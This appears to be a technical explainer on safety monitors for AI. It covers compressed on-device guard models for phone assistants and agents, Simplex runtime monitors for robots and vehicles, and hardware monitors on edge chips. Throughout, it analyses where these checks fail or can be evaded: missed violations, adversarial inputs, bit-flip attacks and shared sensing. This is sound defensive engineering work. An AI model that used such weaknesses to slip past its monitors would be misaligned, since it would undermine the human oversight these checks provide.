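A similarity near 1 means that the layer hardly changes anything. The paper describes low similarity as the sign of a small change, which must be a mistake. Meta cut the model from 16 layers to 12, then reduced each remaining layer from 8,192 neurons to 6,400 by removing those with the weakest average activity. This left about 1.12 billion parameters.

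Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, produced about two-thirds of the total saving. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so Meta divided the weights into groups of 256 and gave each group its own scale:

scale = largest weight in the group / 7.5

stored value = weight / scale, rounded to a whole number from −8 to 7

If the largest weight in a group is 0.15, the scale is 0.02. A weight of 0.047 divided by this scale is 2.35, which rounds to 2, and the phone later reads it as 0.04. Meta also applied this rounding during training, so that the weights could adjust to compensate for the errors.

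The output layer of a language model scores every token the model could write next, about 128,000 in this case. A guard needs only 20 of them, for words such as "safe" and "unsafe" and the numbers of the harm categories. Meta deleted the rest, which reduced the layer from 263 million parameters to 41,000 and saved 131 MB without changing the guard's verdicts.

Finally, the researchers used distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The teacher was Llama Guard 3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. For each token, training minimises the cross-entropy

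L = −Σ p_teacher × ln(p_student)

where the sum runs over the possible tokens. Suppose the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability of 80% and "safe" 20%. A student that says 60% and 40% has a loss of 0.59, and one that matches the teacher has the minimum, 0.50. The student therefore learns how borderline a case is, which a plain label of "unsafe" would not show. Distillation raised the guard's F1 score by 1.3 percentage points over ordinary training. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful:

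F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a Motorola Razr phone, the finished guard took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token and then wrote at least 30 tokens per second. A verdict is a few tokens long, so nearly all the delay comes from reading the text. If the phone checks the prompt before the assistant starts and the answer before the user sees it, the two checks could add around five seconds. The test used only the phone's main processor, and an AI accelerator could be faster.

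### Accuracy after compression

On Meta's own English test data, the 440 MB guard did slightly better than the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B. Llama Guard 3-8B did better than both, with an F1 of 0.939 and a false positive rate of 4.0%, about half that of the 440 MB guard.

The results in other languages are worse:

| Language | F1, uncompressed 1B | F1, 440 MB guard | False positives, uncompressed 1B | False positives, 440 MB guard |
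|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

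The compressed guard's false positive rate rose in six of the eight languages other than English and fell in none, and the average went from 8.1% to 10.9%. These results don't support the claim Fedorov and colleagues make in their introduction, that the guard improves both F1 and the false positive rate in five of the eight. In Portuguese and Vietnamese, F1 rose along with false positives, so the guard must have caught more harm there by flagging more text. An English-only test would have missed these changes.

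Meta didn't publish recall for the compressed 440 MB guard, and nobody can calculate it from these figures without knowing how much of the test data was harmful. Two outside studies tested larger versions but not the compressed one, and their results suggest that recall depends heavily on the test. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026), Llama Guard 3-8B caught 73.6% of harmful English prompts and flagged 4.8% of harmless ones. In *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024), which used a dataset of questions and answers called BeaverTails, the 8B version caught 52% and the uncompressed 1B version 49%, both with a false positive rate of 3%.

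The effect of quantisation alone is easier to see in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' own guard, which has 0.5 billion parameters. Quantising it to 8 bits lowered its average F1 over seven kinds of harm from 0.503 to 0.467. This score measures whether the guard names the right kind of harm, so it doesn't show how many more harmful prompts would get through.

Pruning may do more damage than quantisation. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that quantised assistants kept their refusals better than pruned ones. Meta both pruned and quantised its guard, but the guard classifies requests rather than refusing them, so the finding may not apply to it.

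### Smaller guards since 2024

Meta's later guard, Llama Guard 4, is larger, with 12 billion parameters that take up 6 GB at 4 bits each. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that it has a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% on Meta's own test set. Other developers have built guards much smaller than Meta's phone version, usually by using encoders, which read the text once and output a score instead of generating text.

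*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best phone measurements for such a guard. Its guard, which has 15 million parameters (about 30 MB at 16 bits), decides whether the assistant should answer a prompt. This took about 135 milliseconds on average across a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21, less than a tenth of the delay that Meta reported. Without a guard, three of the seven assistants in the study gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of plainly harmful requests. The guard reduced unsafe answers by at least 87% on average across the seven.

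Nakka and colleagues report a filtering accuracy of 94%, second only to a much larger guard that runs on a server. But all the prompts in that test were harmful, so the figure measures recall and doesn't account for false alarms. On the researchers' own dataset, the guard flagged 2.9% of harmless prompts. Like Google's probes, it reads only prompts, not the assistant's answers.

Encoders also did well in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' test. One with 66 million parameters caught 77.1% of harmful prompts, more than Llama Guard 3-8B, but flagged 10.3% of harmless ones. The guard with 0.5 billion parameters caught 70.8% of harmful prompts and flagged only 3.8% of harmless ones. On a desktop processor, the encoder took 24 milliseconds per prompt and the 0.5-billion-parameter guard took 128. A phone would probably be slower.

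A guard may not need to reason in words before it decides. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained an encoder and a reasoning guard on the same data and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. At a strict false positive rate, the encoder had far higher recall. However, it reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so it would need at least eight passes to cover a 4,000-token conversation and would never process the whole conversation at once.

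Larger guards still have an advantage on harder material. The compact encoders in *GLiNER Guard* (2026) beat Llama Guard 3 on one set of prompts (F1 of 80.2 against 77.2), but trailed larger models on assistants' answers and on languages other than English. The smallest guard in Alibaba's Qwen3Guard family has 0.6 billion parameters and would take 0.3 GB at 4 bits, but no phone timings for it seem to be public. The family's headline scores may also be higher than a developer would get. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) averages the 8B model's results over several test sets, using the better of its strict and loose settings on each, whereas a developer has to choose one setting in advance.

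### Re-using the assistant's weights

A phone that already holds an assistant can use the assistant's knowledge of language for the guard too. Elesedy and colleagues, at Samsung, did this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes what a model does. For a table of weights W, the guard uses

W′ = W + (α / r) × A × B

where α and r are constants and training changes only A and B. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains 4.2 million weights. With r set to 32, as in the study, A has 2,048 rows and 32 columns and B has 32 rows and 2,048 columns, so together they contain 131,000 weights, or 3% as many. The researchers added adapters only to some of the tables in each layer. For the assistant Llama 3.2 1B, the guard needed about 3 million extra parameters in total, or 6 MB at 16 bits. When the phone switches the adapter off, it has exactly the original assistant back.

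The adapter saves memory but not computation. Unlike Anthropic's probes, it changes the model's activations, so the phone has to run the text through the whole model again. If the assistant has 3 billion parameters, each check takes about three times as much computation as a separate 1-billion-parameter guard would. An adapter therefore suits a phone that is short of memory better than one that is short of battery. No one seems to have published how long these checks take on a phone.

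On BeaverTails, the adapter guard for the 1B assistant had a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 16%, compared with 49% and 3% for Llama Guard 3-1B. Much of this gap comes from the choice of test, since the adapter had trained on other BeaverTails examples and Llama Guard 3 probably hadn't. The adapter also flags more exchanges overall, both harmful and harmless. A fairer comparison is with an older 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard that had trained on the same dataset. It had an F1 of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 10%, compared with 0.87 and 16% for the adapter. Matching a model that size with 3 million extra parameters is still impressive, but a guard that flags one in six harmless exchanges would annoy most users.

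A guard built as an adapter on the assistant also inherits any flaw in the assistant's weights. Nakka and colleagues argue that a phone guard should be independent of the assistant, because people download assistants from public collections and someone may have tampered with them.

### Guarding an agent that operates the phone

Some assistants now act as agents that tap buttons, fill in forms and send money, so their guards must read screens as well as text. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) checks each action before the agent carries it out. The guard has about 2 billion parameters. It receives only the current screen and up to three earlier steps, because a phone has no room for the full history.

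If the user asks the agent to pay a friend whose number appeared in a message seven steps ago, the guard can't tell from recent screens whether the recipient is right. MobileGrail therefore keeps short notes on what the user has authorised and what the agent has done, and updates them at every step. In a separate comparison, removing the notes lowered the share of violations that the guard recognised and blocked from 82.8% to 72.8%, and raised the share of harmless tasks that it interrupted from 20.5% to 35.7%.

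Zhang and colleagues timed the guard on a test device with a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a high-end phone chip, and compared it with sending the same checks to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| | MobileGrail on the phone, 4 bits | Gemini 3.8 Flash on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay per action | 4.70 s | 5.11 s |
| Violations recognised and blocked | 71.4% | 95.5% |
| Violations allowed | 19.0% | 3.4% |
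| Harmless tasks interrupted | 14.3% | 7.6% |

The guard blocked the remaining violations without labelling them as violations. The phone was as fast as the server but let through more than five times as many violations. The paper's abstract gives a better figure for the guard, 76.2% of violations blocked, but that figure is for a version with further training, and the researchers timed the version without it.

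Quantising the guard from 16 bits to 4 did little harm here. The 4-bit version recognised 71.4% of violations, compared with 72.8% for the 16-bit version, a difference of about four cases in 290. It also interrupted fewer harmless tasks, 14.3% compared with 18.1%.

The simple formula can greatly underestimate memory use. At 4 bits, 2 billion parameters should take 1 GB, but the guard's process used 3.67 GiB, and total memory use on the device peaked at 5.83 GiB. On the 8 GB phone in the earlier example, that would leave little room for an assistant. A second version of the guard, built on a different model with 1.6 billion parameters, used only 1.10 GiB and took 5.64 seconds, but it was less accurate.

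The phone tests report delay and sometimes memory, but not battery use or heat. As a rough guide, suppose the phone draws 5 watts while the guard runs. A 4.7-second check then uses 23.5 joules, and checking all 20 actions in a task uses 470 joules, or about 0.9% of a 15 watt-hour battery. The checks would also add about a minute and a half to the task. For most people, the delay would probably be a stronger reason to switch the guard off than the battery use.

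In a live test, the better-trained version of the guard reduced the number of fully successful attacks on an agent from 13 to 3 across 110 tasks. The agent also completed 58 tasks instead of 48, because the guard gave it feedback on its errors and let it continue. But the agent had 27 billion parameters, which need 13.5 GB at 4 bits each, too much for nearly any phone. An agent of that size would normally run on a server and receive the user's screens, so running the guard on the phone would not keep those screens private.

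### Checking on the phone or on a server

A guard that runs on a server can be any size and uses almost no memory on the phone, but it needs a connection, and the server receives everything the guard checks. The delays below aren't directly comparable because some guards check short prompts and others check screens.

| Method | Extra memory on the phone | Delay | Text or screens leave the phone | Works offline |
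|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prompt filter (LiteLMGuard) | About 30 MB at 16 bits | 0.135 s | No | Yes |
| Separate guard (Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4) | 440 MB | Up to 2.5 s to the first token | No | Yes |
| Adapter (LoRA-Guard) | About 6 MB, plus working memory | One more pass through the assistant | No | Yes |
| Agent guard (MobileGrail) | 3.67 GiB | 4.7 s per action | No | Yes |
| Server check of an agent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | Almost none | 5.1 s per action | Yes | No |

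Homomorphic encryption could in principle remove the privacy problem by letting a server compute on text it can't read, but this takes enormous resources. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), running Llama Guard separately on encrypted text needed about 140 GiB of additional GPU memory. Letting the guard share the encrypted data with the monitored model avoided this, but cut the number of requests the server could handle at a time from sixteen to eight.

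A cascade is more practical, with a small filter on the phone that sends flagged prompts to a large guard on a server. With LiteLMGuard's false positive rate of 2.9%, about three in every hundred harmless prompts would leave the phone. Many of these would probably be about illness, sex or violence, which users may least want to share. The developer also has to decide whether an offline phone should block everything the filter flags or let the assistant answer without the second check.

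## Simple safety controllers in robots and vehicles

A guard model on a phone has to interpret language or screens, but a robot's monitor can often work from a few measurements, such as speed and distance, without any AI of its own. The best-known design like this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In this design, a complex controller, which today may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simple monitor keeps checking whether a fallback controller could still bring the machine to safety, and switches to the fallback before that stops being possible.

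### Checking the outcome instead of the decision

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proven correct. She runs the fast program and checks that its output is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, she uses bubble sort. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort can take about 500,000. She must also prevent the fast program from changing, adding or deleting items, because a list of a thousand identical numbers would also pass the check. With both safeguards, the output is correct however the fast program works.

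A robot's monitor usually can't check a command in this way, because there may be no single correct way to steer. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to. The monitor rejects any command that might leave the machine unable to recover, and allows all others, even if they look odd.

This requires an exact definition of recovery. The recoverable set R contains every state from which the fallback controller can reach safety without breaking a limit on the way:

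R = {x : starting from x, the fallback controller keeps the machine within its limits and reaches a safe state}

Here x is a list of measured quantities, such as position and speed. Let x′ be the state that the monitor predicts for the end of the next control cycle if the machine obeys the AI. The switching rule is:

- if x′ is in R, carry out the AI's command
- if x′ is not in R, hand control to the fallback controller

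A machine that starts in R can then always recover, because the monitor allows only commands that keep it in R. When the monitor rejects a command, the machine is still in a state that the fallback controller can handle. This holds however good or bad the AI is, provided that R, the prediction and the measurements are right.

Engineers can rarely compute R exactly, so they use a smaller set that they are confident lies inside it. This is safe, but the fallback controller then takes over earlier than it needs to.

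Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the plane within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. The secondary controller has to be able to fly the plane because a plane can't stop in mid-air, whereas braking may be enough for a slow robot on the ground.

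### Why the check doesn't grow with the AI

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a small neural network to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Everything ran on an AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip, a type made for embedded devices. The pendulum's state consists of four numbers, two angles and the speeds at which they change. The researchers approximated R by the states that satisfy

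xᵀPx < 1

where P is a 4-by-4 table of constants that they computed in advance. The left side is close to 0 when the rod is upright and still, and rises as the rod gets harder to save. The fallback controller takes over when it reaches 1 and returns control to the neural network when it falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth.

With n measured quantities, the check takes n² + n multiplications, which is 20 for the pendulum. This number doesn't depend on the size of the neural network, so replacing the 769-parameter network with a 7-billion-parameter model wouldn't change it. In 10,000 measurements, the check never took more than 0.4 microseconds. Getting a command from the neural network took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds, and the longest time was barely within the control period of 4,000 microseconds.

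Even here, Nesti and colleagues simplified the monitor to save resources. It checks the pendulum's current state instead of predicting the next one, so a bad command could in principle push the rod out of R before the next check. They acknowledge this and report that it never happened in their tests.

The safety argument rests on the monitor and the fallback controller, so developers should be able to retrain or replace the AI without redoing that argument. This matters a great deal when the AI changes every few months. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions that make this possible.

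As a machine gets more complex, its recoverable set becomes far harder to find, even though each check remains trivial. A robot with 60 measured quantities would need only 3,660 multiplications per check. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) computes the recoverable set for a wheeled delivery robot whose state has only two quantities, its distance from the planned path and the error in its heading. The computation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback controller. A simple grid with 100 steps per quantity has 10,000 cells for two quantities and a trillion for six. Engineers do this work once, before deployment, so it uses none of the robot's battery, but it may not be feasible for a complicated machine.

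### How delay becomes caution

A vehicle with speed v and braking deceleration a needs v² / (2a) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 6 m/s², this is 400 / 12, or 33.3 m. But the vehicle keeps moving while the monitor takes a measurement, does its calculation and applies the brakes. If this can take t seconds, the monitor must intervene when the distance to an obstacle falls to

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

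| Delay of the monitor | Distance covered during the delay | Distance at which it must intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1 m | 34.3 m |
| 500 ms | 10 m | 43.3 m |

The slower monitor can be just as safe, but it has to take control 9 m earlier, even when the AI was about to brake by itself. Alternatively, the 500 ms monitor can limit the vehicle's speed to about 17.5 m/s (63 km/h) when there is 34.3 m of clear road ahead. A monitor that is short of computing power therefore makes the vehicle drive more slowly or brake earlier, which gives its operator a reason to switch the monitor off.

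These figures assume the vehicle holds its speed during the delay, but a faulty AI might accelerate. If it accelerated at 3 m/s², the fast monitor would have to intervene at 34.8 m and the slow one at 48.9 m, so the gap would widen from 9 m to 14 m.

A monitor that only sounds an alarm needs a much larger margin, because a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 30 m at 20 m/s. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore requires a backup controller and a condition for switching to it, not just an alarm.

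The delay also includes the wait for the next measurement. If a monitor takes a reading every T seconds and needs C seconds to respond, the total delay can reach T + C, because a hazard may appear just after a reading. Nesti and colleagues also built a rover that measures distances with LiDAR, a laser sensor, about ten times a second. At its top speed of 3 m/s, the rover travels about 30 cm between readings, however fast its processor is.

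### Why average overhead is the wrong measure

The braking formula has to use the longest possible delay. A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take to run on a given computer, for any input and any hardware state.

Suppose a monitor takes 10 ms in nearly every cycle but 500 ms in one cycle out of 10,000. Its average is 10.05 ms, and an engineer using that figure would have it intervene 33.5 m from the obstacle. At 20 checks a second, however, a slow cycle occurs about every eight minutes. If the vehicle reaches the 33.5 m mark during a slow cycle, it hits the obstacle. The monitor therefore always has to intervene at 43.3 m, although it almost never needs the extra distance. Average overhead is useful in a data centre, where the operator pays for total compute, but an engineer needs the worst-case time to work out how early a vehicle must brake.

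On the delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues timed 81,749 decisions by the monitor. The average was 0.028 ms and the longest was 4.13 ms, about 150 times as long. Both fit easily into the robot's control period of 50 ms. But *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the longest time in a finite test is not necessarily a worst-case bound. The decisions cover only about 68 minutes of driving. If decisions were independent and delays above 4.13 ms occurred about once every 23 minutes, the test would still have had a 5% chance of missing them all. Jäger and colleagues list a formal timing analysis as future work. Their robot also has a 35-watt Intel Core i7 processor, and the monitor may be much slower on a small embedded chip.

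To establish a true bound, engineers have to analyse every path through the program and how the hardware behaves on each one. This is fairly easy for 20 multiplications. It is harder for a safety filter, which changes the AI's command as little as possible instead of replacing it. Many filters use a control barrier function h(x), which is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

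rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. The closer the machine is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it.

In every cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest change that makes the command safe, and the time this takes can depend on the machine's state. According to *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026), measured times for such a filter are evidence of its worst-case time only when combined with an analysis of the program on the actual hardware. Filters can still be fast enough in practice. The one in *ORN-CBF* (2025) ran 200 times a second on a ground robot's onboard computer.

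A filter interferes less with the AI than a full handover does, but it depends on the same kind of model and measurements. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a small drone with a filter avoided the obstacles in a cluttered hallway but sometimes slightly crossed its calculated boundary. The paper attributes this to modelling errors and changing observations.

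### What happened on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues introduced faults into the delivery robot's main controller. The safety limit required the robot to stay within 1 m of its path, roughly what it would need on a pavement. In 4,000 simulated runs, which used the same equations as the calculation of R, the monitor needed to predict only one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never broke the limit.

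On the real robot, this prediction was far too short. The table adds up the results for three versions of the fallback system, each on circular paths of three sizes:

| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Greatest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

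The switching rule was the same in every test. Its equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay, so the monitor often intervened too late for the robot to recover. Predicting further ahead made the monitor intervene early enough to compensate for these errors. But the researchers found the 0.75-second prediction time by trial and did not prove it was sufficient. Although there were no violations in 70 interventions, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 4%. A robot with different tyres, or an AI that fails in a different way, might need a longer prediction.

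All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred with the most complex version of the fallback system, which can switch between two fallback controllers to speed up recovery. The two versions with a single fallback controller had none in 86 interventions. The numbers are small, but they support Sha's case for keeping the trusted part simple.

The researchers then let a neural network they had trained to imitate a human driver drive the robot around an urban test track. The monitor predicted 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs, it intervened about once per run for roughly a second, not counting interventions at the start and end of the track, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. Because this network drove well and needed little correction, the tests with deliberate faults are better evidence of what the monitor can handle.

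### Sharing a chip with the AI

Even a monitor that needs only half a microsecond can be late if the AI is using the processor or memory. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large AI models running on robots, reports that competition for memory alone can slow some of these models from about 30 updates per second to between 6 and 12 once the robot's sensors are active. At 20 m/s, a vehicle would travel 0.7 m between updates at the original rate and 1.7 to 3.3 m at the reduced rate.

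The Simplex architecture lets the fallback controller take over when the neural network misses its deadline, because the pendulum's monitor also checks whether a new command has arrived. There is no similar backup when the monitor is late. Grover and colleagues report that ordinary operating system activity causes delays of 5 to 20 ms on robots that run Linux, and they warn that background processing of LiDAR data may interrupt safety monitors. A 20 ms delay lasts two cycles of a control loop that runs 100 times a second.

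Sha therefore requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. Nesti and colleagues try to do this with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. On the pendulum, the virtual machine with the monitor and the fallback controller had one of the chip's four main processor cores and 256 MB of memory. The neural network's virtual machine had the other three cores and 2 GB. On the rover, the safety side needed two cores, which left two for the AI.

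The overhead, measured in reserved cores, is 33% for the pendulum and 100% for the rover. These figures overstate the overhead of monitoring, because the same cores also handle sensors and motors, which the machines would need anyway. But they are much closer to the real overhead than the 0.4 microseconds of arithmetic, because the AI can't use a reserved core even when the monitor is idle, which is most of the time.

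Reserving a core for the monitor doesn't isolate it from heat. Grover and colleagues describe how a busy AI accelerator can heat the whole chip until the ordinary processor slows down as well. Engineers who calculate the monitor's worst-case running time on such a chip have to assume its lowest clock speed. They could instead give the monitor its own small chip, but that adds weight, wiring and expense.

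### Hard-coded limits on single actions

On the smallest devices, the monitor may be just a list of limits. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) proposes a design for AI agents that control physical equipment. The AI can run on a local computer or in the cloud. A hard-coded, non-AI layer checks each command before the device carries it out and blocks those that would, for example, overheat a boiler or move a robotic arm outside its safe range.

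The microcontrollers in this proposal typically have less than 512 KB of working memory. Meta's 440 MB guard for phones is more than 800 times that size, but a check that compares a number with a limit needs only a few instructions. Rüb and Gerhards estimate that a microcontroller can react locally in under a millisecond, whereas asking an AI in the cloud takes 100 ms or more. Their evaluation is conceptual; they have not measured a complete system, and they leave testing the safety layer to future work.

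A limit on single commands is also weaker than a recoverable set, because a series of harmless commands can add up to a dangerous state. "Heat for one more minute" may be safe the first time but unsafe the tenth, so the check has to use the boiler's temperature as well as the command. If the water warms another 5 degrees after the heater switches off, the device has to cut the heat 5 degrees below the limit, just as a vehicle has to brake before it reaches an obstacle.

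### Hazards that a simple rule misses

Such a rule covers only hazards that engineers can write as conditions on measured quantities. The delivery rule checks only the robot's distance from the path, so it would let the robot drive into a pedestrian standing on the path. Engineers could add a rule about obstacles, but other hazards have no obvious formula. For example, a household robot that brings someone the wrong medicine may stay within every limit on speed and force.

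*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that runtime checks in driving have dealt mainly with problems such as collisions and leaving the road, and less with whether a command still lets the vehicle complete its mission and keep out of restricted areas.

The measurements may also depend on AI. "Brake when an obstacle is 34.3 m away" is a simple rule, but a vehicle that has only cameras typically needs a neural network to find the obstacle and estimate its distance. If the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor doesn't brake for them. The chain of safety checks then ends in a neural network that nothing else checks. The monitor also needs more than the small amount of compute the rule takes, because it can't work without that network. Grover and colleagues note that runtime monitors generally depend on the same sensing as the AI they supervise.

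Engineers can avoid this with a sensor that measures the hazard directly. The rover's monitor uses only LiDAR, which measures distances without a neural network. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor limits the rover to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms. In another test, they doubled the neural network's speed commands to simulate an attack, and the monitor reduced them near the walls. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't provide a failure rate.

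Besides adding the price of the sensor, this approach causes unnecessary stops. The rover's monitor measures how far away an object is but can't identify it, so it would stop for an empty bag as readily as for a child. After each stop, the neural network can't drive again until a person approves. Nesti and colleagues kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small because larger ones would have caused many false alarms in a corridor two metres wide. The sensor also isn't fully independent of the AI, because the neural network steers using the same LiDAR distances. The camera is used only to detect a code that marks the end of the course, so a LiDAR fault could give both the AI and the monitor wrong distances.

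The other option is to assume the worst about whatever the monitor can't measure well. If a distance estimate could be 10% too high, the 50 ms monitor has to intervene at an estimated 37.8 m instead of 34.3 m. If the road might be wet, and the brakes might therefore achieve only 3 m/s², it has to intervene at 67.7 m. Not knowing the state of the road adds 33 m to the margin, while making the monitor ten times slower added only 9 m. An engineer with spare computing power might do better to use it for estimating the road's grip than for running the check faster, provided she can trust the estimate. Wider margins help only when the size of the error has a known limit, and they can't protect a pedestrian whom the sensors don't detect.

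## Monitors built into edge AI chips

Reserving processor cores for a monitor keeps the AI from delaying it, but those cores sit idle most of the time. Engineers can instead build the monitor as a separate circuit, no larger than its calculation requires. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) puts such a circuit on the same chip as the AI. *3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes a second layer of silicon that manufacturers would bond to the AI chip, with room for its own AI models. TERMon runs on a development board, but nobody seems to have built the second layer.

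### Recording what normal looks like

TERMon monitors a neural network with about 600,000 parameters that sorts pictures into ten classes, such as cats and ships. For each picture, the monitor receives eight numbers. Two are the average and the spread of the pixel values. Three describe activations inside the network: an average, the share that are zero, and the largest value. The last three describe how confident the network is in its answer.

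The researchers ran an uncorrupted copy of the network on 50,000 pictures and recorded the normal range of each number for each class. They wanted a false positive rate of 1%, so they allowed each of the eight numbers to fall outside its range 0.125% of the time. The monitor flags a picture if any number falls outside the range for the class that the network chose. Each class has about 5,000 pictures, so each limit depends on only the three or so most extreme ones. Even so, the false positive rate on 8,000 new pictures was 1.03%, close to the 1% target.

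To check all the ranges at once, TERMon uses ternary matching, in which each position of a stored pattern is 1, 0 or "don't care". Suppose that one of the eight numbers normally lies between 2 and 5 for cats and between 4 and 8 for ships, and takes only whole values. The circuit compares it with four thresholds (1, 3, 5 and 8) and writes a 1 for each threshold that the number exceeds. With x for "don't care", the patterns are 1x00 for cats and 11x0 for ships:

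| Number | Code | Matches cat (1x00) | Matches ship (11x0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1000 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1100 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 1110 | No | Yes |
| 9 | 1111 | No | No |

A cat's number always exceeds 1 and never exceeds 5 or 8, which fixes three positions. It may or may not exceed 3, so the second position doesn't matter. If the network classifies a picture as a cat and the number is 7, the third position conflicts with the pattern and the monitor raises a flag.

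The real circuit uses 20 thresholds for each number, which gives a 160-bit code, and compares the code with all ten class patterns at once. In every test, it made the same decision as an exact numerical comparison, because the thresholds sit exactly at the limits of the ranges. An earlier version with evenly spaced thresholds flagged only 2.0% of the pictures that one badly damaged network processed, while the final design flagged 66.6%.

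TERMon has only ten ternary patterns, so it can store them in ordinary registers instead of the special lookup memory that computers use for large numbers of patterns. The thresholds and patterns take up 5,760 bits, or 720 bytes.

### Severe damage and subtle damage

Radiation or a deliberate attack on the memory can flip bits in a network's weights, and the network may then give wrong answers with high confidence. To imitate this, Sateesan and Dushku flipped up to 500 random bits in three separate sequences and tested the network at six points along each. They did this for 32-bit weights and for 8-bit floating-point weights:

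| Weights | Versions with accuracy intact | Pictures flagged | Versions with accuracy ruined | Pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8 | 1.0–1.1% | 10 | 66.5–100% |
| 8-bit floating point | 13 | 0.9–1.0% | 5 | 100% |

The monitor detected harmful damage and ignored harmless damage. This suits a satellite or a remote sensor, where restoring the model after every flipped bit would take a lot of resources. A check on the weights would report every change, including harmless ones.

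The TERMon paper describes the monitor's detection as proportional to the harm, but its tests can't establish this. Every version tested lost either at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy or at least 49.6, so the results don't show whether the monitor would detect a loss of five or ten points. The harmful 8-bit cases were particularly easy to detect because the bit flips had turned a weight into an invalid value, which a much simpler check could find. The table also suggests more separate failures than there were. One sequence had the same 49.6-point loss after 50, 100 and 200 flips, presumably from the same early damage.

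Many edge chips store weights as integers. In TERMon's tests with 8-bit and 4-bit integers, 500 random bit flips hardly changed the accuracy, so there was almost nothing to detect. An attacker's carefully chosen flips can do much more damage, but the tests didn't include any. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) examined an 8-bit integer classifier and found that its largest activation stayed within the normal range in every failure. The largest activation is one of the eight numbers TERMon uses, and a limit on it would have caught none of these failures.

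TERMon is also weak at recognising bad pictures. It flagged 76% of pictures with severely distorted contrast, because the spread of pixel values is one of the eight numbers. It flagged only 15% of pictures with heavy artificial fog and less than 6% of those with any other severe distortion. It flagged 13.6% of photographs of house numbers, which the network had never trained on. It flagged 16.1% of pictures altered by one method to fool the network, and 1.3% of those altered by another.

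A larger lookup probably wouldn't solve this. When Sateesan and Dushku gave a more sophisticated software detector 224 extra measurements from inside the network, its detection rate for house numbers rose only from 4.9% to 5.4%.

TERMon raises an alarm only when it has flagged two of the last three pictures. If it flags each picture independently with probability p, the chance of an alarm in any window of three is

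P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

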